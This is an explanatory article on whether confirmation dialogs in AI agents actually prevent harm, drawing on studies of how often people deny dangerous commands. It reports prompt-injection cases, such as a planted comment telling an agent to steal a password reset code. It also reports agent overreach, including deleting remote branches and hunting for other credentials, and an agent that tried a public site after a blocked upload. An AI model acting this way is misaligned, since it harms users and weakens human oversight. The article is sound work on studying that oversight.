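# Confirmation dialogs for AI agents that feel safe without reducing harm

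## What is a confirmation dialog supposed to prevent?

A confirmation dialog asks a person to approve or deny an action before a computer carries it out. Ordinary software has long used such dialogs, for example before overwriting a file. They are now also a standard part of AI agents, which are systems that do tasks by running commands, sending messages, buying things or taking other actions. An agent can delete the wrong files or send a private document to a stranger, and the dialog gives the user a chance to refuse first.

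A confirmation dialog can make people feel safer while preventing little harm. Measures that do this are called security theatre. Other restraint features, meaning any visible feature that a company presents as holding its agent back, may have the same problem. To judge whether a particular product's feature does, one needs to know which harms it could stop and what must happen for it to stop them.

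### What users see

An agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The model cannot click or delete anything by itself. Instead, it writes a request, known as a tool call, to use one of the tools that the surrounding software offers. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a research prototype from Microsoft, describes a web agent with one tool for clicking buttons and another for scrolling the page. In a programming agent, a tool call is often a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system to do something, such as delete a folder.

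The dialog sits between the request and its execution. In the framework that *SemaClaw* (2026) describes, the software halts at the tool call, shows the user the tool's name, the proposed details (which folder, which recipient) and a reason for the action, and waits for an answer. OpenAI's browser agents of 2025 instead relied on the model to recognise when to ask. A model trained to ask can fail to do so, whereas a software rule fires whenever its condition holds. In an example from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers the first of those agents, a user wants every email under one label deleted. The agent selects the emails, writes that it is about to delete them and asks whether to proceed.

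Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode that shows a confirmation dialog before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to the company's documentation. Manual mode used to be the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions on most subscriptions would start in Auto mode, where a second model reviews the actions, so many users now rarely see the dialog.

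Other designs ask the user to approve a whole plan. Magentic-UI lists the steps it intends to take, lets the user rewrite them, and begins only when the user accepts. Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent can read and explore but normally cannot edit the user's code until the user approves the plan. When approving it, the user can choose to check each edit by hand or leave the rest to automated review. A user who chooses automated review has approved a description of the work and will see few of the actions that follow.

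A diff compares the old lines of a file with the new ones. A confirmation dialog can show a diff before the agent edits the file. Some programmers prefer to read diffs afterwards, and Claude Code has a mode for them in which the agent edits files in its working directory without asking. A diff read after the edit can't prevent a bad change, but it helps the user undo it.

OpenAI required users to supervise its agents on sensitive websites. Operator had a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sites such as email services if the user became inactive or left the page. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, did the same once it was logged in to an email or bank account. OpenAI has since withdrawn both products. The newer cloud browser in ChatGPT could not sign in to websites or make payments at launch. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it is designed to ask the user before taking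 actions that are hard to undo or that commit the user to something.

### How the dialogs differ

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) is the broadest survey of these designs. It covers 21 agents in production, 59 academic papers and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. It found that 15 of the 21 agents ask for approval while they run. The information on products came from public documentation, so the survey records what companies say their agents do.

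Most of the 15 ask about a single command or call. A few put something larger before the user. Devin, a coding agent, has one checkpoint for its plan and another for the finished code, and Google's Gemini CLI can ask for wider access than it started with. The products differ more in what triggers the dialog:

- every action, or nearly every action, as in Claude Code's Manual mode
- an attempt to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach (Codex, OpenAI's coding agent)
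- an estimate that the action is risky (the code editor Cursor)
- a match with a list of known dangerous commands
- a rule that the user has written
- low confidence on the agent's part, an option in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Magentic-UI combines two approaches. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always brings up a dialog, and scrolling never does. When the agent clicks a button, which might do anything, a separate model judges whether to show one.

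The simplest dialogs offer yes and no. The most common variant in production also lets the user approve later actions like the current one. A confirmation card in ChatGPT can offer up to four answers, which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists as deny, allow once, allow low-risk actions and always allow. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user correct the details of an action before approving it, and Devin accepts comments on its plan. Users who approve later actions in advance do so without seeing them. Wang and colleagues observe that each "always allow" click enlarges the set of actions that run without confirmation.

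They also found that the most informative dialogs, those that show diffs or plans, appear with the rarer kinds of approval. The usual dialog shows one line of raw command text, and some products show little more than a question asking whether to allow the action.

### Which harms a user could stop

OpenAI sorted the risks of Operator by whether the model, the website or the user is at fault. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also separates the model's honest mistakes from its overeager behaviour. Together, the two lists give four main sources of harm, and a dialog shown to the user is more likely to prevent some than others.

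Confirmation dialogs are best suited to preventing mistakes by the agent. OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 typical tasks and counted 13 errors, five of which were hard to reverse or possibly severe. These included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The user knows the right recipient and date, and can catch the error if the dialog shows that detail. Other mistakes are harder for the user to spot. An agent may mistake a shared database for a test copy, and a user who makes the same mistake will approve the action.

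Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, whether or not it does damage. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other credentials to use. The user is best placed to say what the request covered, which is Wang and colleagues' main argument for keeping people involved. But overreach resembles competent problem-solving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user meant it to do, but a command on its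 own shows neither.

Prompt injections are instructions hidden in content the agent reads, written to make it act against its user. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes an agent that is researching a restaurant for a group dinner and finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to another site. The user would have every reason to refuse. But the attacker can now influence the agent, including how it describes its next step, and can try to make that step look like part of the task. OpenAI calls confirmations in this role "speed bumps". Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an independent commentary on Anthropic's announcement, treats accidental damage and injection as separate problems and worries more about injection. A dialog also can't stop an injection that only leads the agent to give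 its user a false answer, because there is no action to confirm.

A confirmation dialog is useless against harmful requests by the user, because the same user answers the dialog. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists user confirmations as a safeguard against prompt injection and mistakes, but not against harmful tasks, where the company relied on training the model to refuse. It does list watch mode for harmful tasks, which is odd, because the person supervising the agent would again be the one who made the request.

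Anthropic names another possible cause, a model that pursues its own goal. For the user reading the dialog, this resembles prompt injection because the action serves a purpose other than the user's, and the dialog's description of it may be unreliable.

### The chain that must hold

Even where the user would object to an action, one click of "deny" is the third of four things that must happen. Take all the harmful actions that an agent attempts and that its user would not want. The dialog stops the harm only as far as these four shares allow:

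- a, the share of those actions for which a dialog appears
- f, the share of those dialogs that show the real effect of the action
- d, the share of accurate dialogs that the person denies
- h, the share of denials after which the agent does not reach the same harm by another route

Each share counts only the cases that got through the step before, so they multiply:

share of harm stopped = a × f × d × h

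This assumes that people approve every dialog that misdescribes the action. People sometimes refuse for unrelated reasons, so the assumption is slightly too pessimistic, but it makes little difference to the examples below.

Any one of these links can fail on its own. An earlier "always allow" can keep the dialog from appearing, and a command that runs a script may not show what the script does. The last link is easy to overlook, but an agent can respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the same thing. An agent at Anthropic did this after a technical failure. When its upload to an internal drive failed, it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and automated review blocked it. In its automated mode, Anthropic therefore instructs a blocked agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block. For dialogs, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting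 users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

Suppose that a = 0.95, f = 0.8 and h = 0.9. These values are illustrative and don't describe any particular product. There is some evidence for d, but it varies widely. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers denied 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. With d = 0.136, the dialog stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.136 × 0.9 = 0.093 of the harm, or about 9%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants denied about 60% of dialogs about overreach (they approved 96 of 238). With d = 0.6, the dialog stops about 41% of the harm. The two experiments used different actions and different people, so these results give a range but can't show which product does better.

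The arithmetic shows which improvements would prevent the most harm. At d = 0.136, perfecting the other three links would raise the harm stopped from 9% to only 13.6%. A user who denied every accurately described harmful action would stop 68%, and any further gains would have to come from the agent and the dialog. However, the formula weights all harmful actions equally, so a lost database counts the same as a misaddressed email. A company that cared mostly about rare disasters would want to calculate the four shares for those alone.

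A dialog can meet other standards and still fail this test. As a product feature, it works if it appears when it should and the task resumes after the click. As a record of consent, it works if the log shows who approved what, even if the harm goes ahead. In the overreach experiment, participants who had written permission rules beforehand let 148 overreaching actions through, 133 of them with a person's explicit approval at the time. A dialog can also simply reassure users. *Safety and approvals*, a help page for Mistral AI's agent Work, says that "Nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off on it." That promise would hold even if the user signed off on every harmful step.

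## How often do people stop a dangerous action when an agent asks?

The denial rate, d in the formula above, is hard to measure in ordinary use because users who approve a dangerous action may never learn that it was dangerous. Researchers instead plant dangerous actions and count how many people refuse them. Measured rates range from 13.6% to about two thirds, and differences in study design probably explain much of the variation.

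### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one confirmation dialog changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

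Of the 1,053 testers, 143 denied the command, or 13.6%. Each tester decided once, so the margin of error from chance alone is about two percentage points either way. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic published the two counts in which the tester and the model disagreed (800 and 6), and the others follow by subtraction:

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
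|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the model would have stopped 943 commands, six more than automated review alone, because testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the model let through. This assumes that people answer the same way when they know a model is also checking.

The testers also denied fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more dialogs, while automated review blocked a steady share throughout. The low early rate matters more than the decline, because even then about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous dialog appeared at a random point in the session. If it came late mainly for testers who clicked quickly, part of the decline would reflect differences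 between testers.

### Reasons for caution about the result

The testers had no projects of their own at stake. A developer whose own database is about to be deleted has more reason to read the dialog and is more likely to recognise the database's name. Knowing about the evaluation might have made the testers more careful, or it might have led them to assume that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

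Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in the announcement that made automated review the default, and the announcement doesn't list the commands. Willison accepted the general conclusion and called confirmation fatigue real, but pointed out that automated review still missed 11% of the commands. Automated review also did better in Anthropic's separate comparison of flagged sessions from real use, but that comparison measured harm, not how people answered dialogs.

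A more basic gap is that Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer wrongly blocked safe commands in this test. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% on dangerous commands and be useless. The closest substitute is a test of an earlier version of automated review, which Anthropic published in March 2026. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' work, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

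Those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Users have an advantage over the model because they know what they agreed to, but the August experiment gave them little chance to use it, since the commands were clearly dangerous whatever the task. The 800-to-6 result is therefore good evidence about blatant danger but weaker evidence about overreach. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems.

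### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of confirmation dialogs, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. In March it had put the figure at 93%. Neither number says much about safety, because most of the actions are harmless and deserve approval. If p is the share of dialogs about dangerous actions, d the denial rate and b the share of safe actions that users deny, then:

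share of all dialogs denied = p × d + (1 − p) × b

An overall approval rate doesn't measure how often people stop dangerous actions. Suppose 1% of dialogs concern a dangerous action. Users who denied every dangerous action and 2% of the safe ones would approve about 97% of dialogs, and so would users who denied no dangerous actions and 3% of the safe ones.

Anthropic contrasts it with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. This rate suggests that many people read plans before they answer, but it doesn't show that they are looking for danger. A user may reject a plan because it takes a clumsy approach or leaves out a feature, and rejecting it is a normal way to get a better one.

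In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in while an agent works. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

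The survey also asked whether developers review actions closely before approving them, which approval rates can't show. Of the 203 developers, 64% said that they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36%). Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not reliably different from the rest (61% against 67% often approved some type of action without close review). Careful code review offers little protection against a command that deletes data or sends it away, because the damage may leave no trace in the code.

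These are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample. People may also understate a habit that sounds careless.

Many users have turned some of the dialogs off. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a dialog. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code the agent gives it, so such a rule permits almost anything. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode.

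These settings lower *a*, the share of harmful actions for which a dialog appears. If harmful actions were equally common in all sessions, *a* could be at most 0.75, compared with 0.95 in the earlier example. Some of the sessions without checks may run in a sandbox, where they can do less damage, but Anthropic's figures don't count those sessions separately.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, a dialog did not make the command's effect clear (some reports involved both). Reports of damage leave out cases where a dialog worked, so they can't show how often people stop a dangerous action. They suggest that missing dialogs contribute to more of the known failures than unclear ones do.

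### A game with many more threats

People stopped dangerous actions much more often in a browser game than in Anthropic's experiment. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands are threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs and found that the average player missed a third of the threats.

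Players were best at catching plainly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. They missed 11.7% of these, but 35% of commands that read files outside the task, such as the file that holds a user's cloud credentials. The threat they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of players approved. The tool npm runs scripts that a project stores under short names, and this script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script's contents in a log just above the dialog.

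Unlike Anthropic's experiment, the game also measured how often people blocked safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time, and a legitimate change of download server 59% of the time. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some players denied everything. A denial rate of two thirds therefore overstates how well people distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

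The overreach experiment described earlier, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also gave people many actions to refuse. The table shows the group that had to answer a dialog for every action:

| Study | Actions that people should refuse | What people were doing | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one dialog per session | programming tasks | 13.6% |
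| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 7 of 18 (39%) | supervising an agent | about 60% |
| Wauters | about 34% | judging commands in a game | about 66% |

Session length can explain only a small part of the gap. A run of the game lasted about ten commands on average, far fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst. But even early in a session, those testers refused only about 17%. Short sessions are common in this research. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each. The game's players improved over the first few commands and then missed more towards the end, though Wauters notes that the stress of the clock running out could also explain the later misses.

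Knowing about the test probably matters more. Players knew their job was to find threats, and they had nothing else to do. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish programming work and didn't know anyone was watching their approvals. The players had also chosen to play, many perhaps after seeing the game on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

The remaining difference is the share of threats. A player who denies a command at random in the game has about one chance in three of being right, while a tester who has seen 50 safe dialogs has good reason to expect the next one to be safe too. None of the three studies varied only the share of threats, but researchers in other fields have.

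### Why people miss rare threats

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an effect that psychologists have studied with airport baggage images and medical scans. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets in some experiments where 10% or fewer of the images contain one. Training doesn't remove the problem. In a mammography study, *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, clinicians missed cancers when 1 in 100 cases had cancer that they found when half of the cases did. The rare cancers also came up during real work and the common ones in an obvious experiment, but one would expect clinicians to try harder with real patients.

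Whether a person spots a target depends on how well they can tell it from harmless items, which psychologists call sensitivity, and how much evidence they need before raising an alarm, which psychologists call the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets were rare with searches where about half the trials had one. When targets were rare, the criterion moved by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", a very large shift, but sensitivity did not reliably change.

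A shift in the criterion could by itself produce a gap as large as the one between the game and Anthropic's experiment. Suppose a person denies 66% of threats and 20% of safe commands. In the standard model, sensitivity is the difference between these two rates after converting each to a z-score, its position on a normal curve:

sensitivity = z(0.66) − z(0.20) = 0.41 − (−0.84) = 1.25

If the same person becomes more reluctant to object and denies only 3% of safe commands, the model predicts they will deny about 27% of threats. If they deny only 1% of safe commands, it predicts they will deny about 14% of threats. The 20% figure is an assumption because Wauters gives no overall rate for safe commands. The two studies also used different threats. Still, people equally able to tell threats from safe commands could produce both results.

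*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) provides the closest evidence from computer security. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks when automation removes most of them. The same could happen with agents. When a developer makes an agent safer, dialogs for dangerous actions become rarer, and users may then deny a smaller share of them. Total harm can still fall, because there are fewer dangerous actions to catch.

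The laboratory numbers may not apply directly to dialogs. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, with smaller studies reporting larger shifts, so the true effect is probably smaller than 1.8. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people do the opposite and count more items as targets when real ones become rare. Users of agents get partial feedback. They see the work continue after a safe approval but may never learn that another approval leaked a password.

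### Noticing a compromised agent

A dangerous command is fairly easy to recognize when the dialog spells it out, but an attacker who has taken over an agent through prompt injection will often give the user much less evidence. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice such attacks. Each of their 303 participants completed three of nine tasks with an agent the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's ranking of job applicants. In another, a malicious email led the agent to send out private information and delete the evidence.

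The participants saw one of three kinds of warning. They noticed something unusual 8.6% of the time with a single notice at the start, 20% with a reminder beside every answer from the agent, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious and made the user acknowledge it. These figures are generous because they count "unsure" as noticing. Li and colleagues found that only 2.7% correctly described the attack.

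The percentages appear to count tasks rather than people, since 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at some point. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes for the three warnings, so the ranking of the warnings is more trustworthy than the exact differences. The results don't show how often people would deny a harmful action, because no dialog offered one for approval and the researchers only asked after the tasks whether participants had noticed anything.

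The alert, which most resembles a confirmation dialog, helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web search task, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert. In the email task, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. An alert gets people's attention, but they still need a way to find out what is wrong. Some participants who missed the attack took the alerts as a sign that the system was trustworthy and said they trusted AI agents more afterwards.

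People can also miss problems that have no visible symptom, even when no attacker is involved. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants readily found the faults that made an automatic check fail. When the faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and were still highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed it, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it. A dangerous command in a confirmation dialog also has no visible symptom, because nothing has gone wrong yet when the person is asked to approve it.

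### Expertise and awareness of risk

Technical expertise gave no clear advantage in the experiment by Li and colleagues. People with advanced expertise noticed slightly less often than others under every kind of warning, for example 22.2% against 26.5% with the interrupting alert. These differences are small, so they are weak support for the "expert's paradox" that Li and colleagues infer, in which specialists judge the quality of the agent's work and take its honesty for granted.

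Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help much either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

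Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Because this is survey data, it can't show whether inspecting diffs made these developers more careful or whether they were already careful.

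## Why do people stop reading repeated warnings?

People give less attention to a repeated signal that is usually harmless. Psychologists call this habituation, and it may be one reason why Anthropic's testers denied fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. A habituated person may hardly look at the dialog, whereas the effect of rare threats described above may lead someone to read it and still approve too readily because they expect every command to be safe. Some users may also have decided that reading isn't worth their time. Computer security researchers have studied both explanations since long before AI agents existed.

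### Licence agreements and app permissions

Many programs make people accept a long licence agreement, and most people learn to click "accept" without reading it. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, examined whether this habit carries over to other dialogs. They showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. The more a version looked like a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite requests and button labels that stressed the user's freedom to choose made people less likely to consent, although findings in social psychology had suggested the opposite.

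Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the help page to separate considered answers from reflexive ones. They concluded that people had become used to dialogs that left them no real choice, and blindly accepted anything similar. If so, a user can be habituated to an agent's confirmation dialog on the first day, because they have spent years clicking whichever button makes other dialogs go away.

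People often ignored app permissions too. Android phones at that time listed what an app wanted to do, such as sending text messages at the user's expense, before the user installed it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others use their phones in a laboratory. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions, and in the laboratory 17% did look. According to slides by Egelman (2012), one of Felt's co-authors, 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed. The laboratory group was small (17% is about four people), but its result was close to the survey's.

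People who have never noticed a list can't have grown tired of it, so this isn't clear evidence of habituation. To show habituation, researchers have to follow the same people over time, as Anderson, Vance and colleagues did in a series of experiments from 2015 onwards. Brain scans showed that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repeat. In a later experiment, attention declined over a five-day working week but partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment after that, people heeded permission warnings on their own phones less and less. Attention lasted longer in both the lab and the field when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

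### What 25 million browser warnings showed

By 2013 many security experts believed that people ignored nearly all warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against the behaviour of real users. The browsers Firefox and Chrome collect usage data from people who agree to share it, and this data covered 25.4 million warnings, most of them shown in May and June 2013. For each type of warning, the table gives the share that users clicked through to reach the website anyway:

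| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of the six warnings stopped most people. The exception, Chrome's identity warning, accounted for 16.7 million of the 25.4 million displays.

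People mostly obeyed the malware and phishing warnings, which were accurate, and were much more willing to override identity warnings, which were usually false alarms. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list of dangerous sites that had very few errors. An identity warning appears when a site's certificate, a file that proves who runs the site, fails a check. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but usually a careless site owner has let the certificate expire or set it up wrongly.

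Accuracy can't explain why Chrome users overrode identity warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Akhawe and Felt considered several reasons:

- Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who avoids one faulty site and visits another nine times would have a rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.
- Chrome gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal. If people are most careful on those sites, this removed many cautious decisions from Chrome's figures. It could account for at most 15 of the 37 percentage points.
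- Firefox's warning showed a policeman and had the word "untrusted" in its title.
- Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one.

Akhawe and Felt doubted that requiring extra clicks to bypass a warning deterred people. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks, 84% also made the third, and Chrome's malware warning took more clicks than Firefox's but stopped fewer people. Google later got more people to heed Chrome's identity warning by redesigning it, which raised the share who did so from 37% to 62%.

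Chrome users showed signs of fatigue. The most common kind of identity error caused 56% of these warnings, and users clicked through 82% of those, about half within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 18% of the warnings, and users clicked through 57% of those, more slowly. This fits habituation, although people may also have had good reasons to treat the two errors differently. Some Firefox users seem to have thought about their choice, since 21% of those who opened the final dialog cleared a ticked box that would have made the browser trust the site permanently.

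Agent confirmation dialogs are probably closer to identity warnings than to malware warnings. Most of them concern harmless actions, as most identity warnings did. A malware warning advises the user to leave, and doing so loses them access to one website, whereas a typical agent dialog gives no advice, and denying the action holds up the user's own work.

The browser data also supports the earlier doubts about the low denial rate in Anthropic's experiment. In a laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt discuss, 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox identity warning, compared with 33% of real users who saw a slightly newer version. More than 40% of the participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have approved dangerous commands for the same reasons.

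### When ignoring warnings is rational

The usual response to people who ignore warnings is to educate them. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that the users are right and the experts have miscalculated. Security advice costs everyone a little effort every day, while an attack harms only a few people a year. If advice reduces the chance of harm by Δp and the harm costs H, following it makes sense only when:

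cost of following the advice < Δp × H

Suppose that an attack hits 1% of users each year and that each victim spends 10 hours repairing the damage. The average loss is 0.1 hours per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack. Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing in the United States, where direct losses were about $60 million a year, most of it covered by banks. Divided among 180 million people online, that came to 33 cents each, or less than three minutes' work at the minimum wage.

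Identity warnings, which appear when a site's certificate is faulty, performed worst. Herley found no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, so they didn't trigger the warning. But Herley also thought that attackers avoided certificates because a faulty one would trigger it. If so, the warnings did some good by deterring attacks, which a count of the users they rescued would miss.

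The argument carries over to agents. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, volunteers who saw a conventional confirmation dialog took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer and denied 45% of the harmful requests. Assume that one dialog in 10,000 concerns a dangerous action. With t for the reading time, and p and d again for the share of dangerous dialogs and the denial rate:

reading time per dangerous action met = t / p = 16.3 seconds × 10,000 ≈ 45 hours

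reading time per dangerous action stopped = t / (p × d) = 45 hours / 0.45 ≈ 100 hours

A user who reads every dialog therefore saves time overall only if the average dangerous action would set them back more than 100 hours of work. Reading them all could be worthwhile to avoid losing a company's customer database, but not to avoid losing an afternoon's code.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of one in 10,000. At one in 1,000, the time per action stopped falls to 10 hours. The 45% is probably too high for everyday use, because half of the requests in that experiment were harmful and people object less when threats are rare. With the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment and the original rate of one in 10,000, the time rises to about 330 hours.

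Users notice the delay that dialogs cause, though few will calculate it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the user writes four prompts, and each leads to about 10 actions by the agent. If all 40 actions brought up a dialog, the user would spend 11 minutes of the session reading dialogs. The real figure is lower because many actions, such as reading project files, need no approval.

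Users can stop far more dangerous actions per hour of reading if they read only some of the dialogs. Suppose that 90% of dangerous actions fall among the 5% of dialogs that mention deletion, passwords or outside servers. A user who reads only those spends a little over two hours per 10,000 dialogs and, at a denial rate of 45%, stops 0.4 dangerous actions. That is less than six hours for each one stopped. But this user may miss a dangerous action that looks routine, like the `npm run analyze` command that most players of the browser game approved.

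Herley's argument is weaker for agents because it counts only the losses of the people who make the effort, and an agent can also harm others. If a developer saves 16 seconds by approving a command without reading the dialog, and the command leaks customer records, the customers bear most of the damage. Skipping the dialog can then be rational for the developer but bad overall. The argument also depends on users having a fair idea of the danger. If most of the expected harm comes from a few disasters, most users will never see one, and their experience will make the dialogs look more pointless than they are.

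Habituation and rational neglect call for different remedies. If attention fades against the user's will, changing the dialog's appearance could help. A user who has correctly judged the dialogs a waste of time would only find this annoying. That user would need fewer dialogs, with a larger share that warn of real dangers.

### What practitioners say about their own habits

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, contains evidence for both explanations. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those 107 respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

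One interviewee worried about permissions at first but eventually "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again, which describes habituation well. Another complained that using an agent is pointless if "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which is closer to Herley's argument. Deadlines made this worse for a third interviewee, who, with three hours left to deliver some work, would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

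Many respondents described the selective reading that the calculation above favours. 77% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write or delete something or to gain wider access to the computer, and 64% when a request is unexpected. These self-reports may overstate how carefully people read. For example, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with how many respondents skim, approve by default or have grown careless.

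Researchers have warned that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline and should not count as evidence of what the user wants. Some proposed systems learn from a user's past decisions which actions to allow in future. If the user approved an action by reflex, such a system would keep allowing it.

### From approving to interrupting

The same behaviour may instead mean that experienced users have found a better way to supervise, which is to let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. In the practitioner survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

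Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage data from Claude Code, collected when the product still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's prompt and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic concludes that oversight depends on whether people can intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

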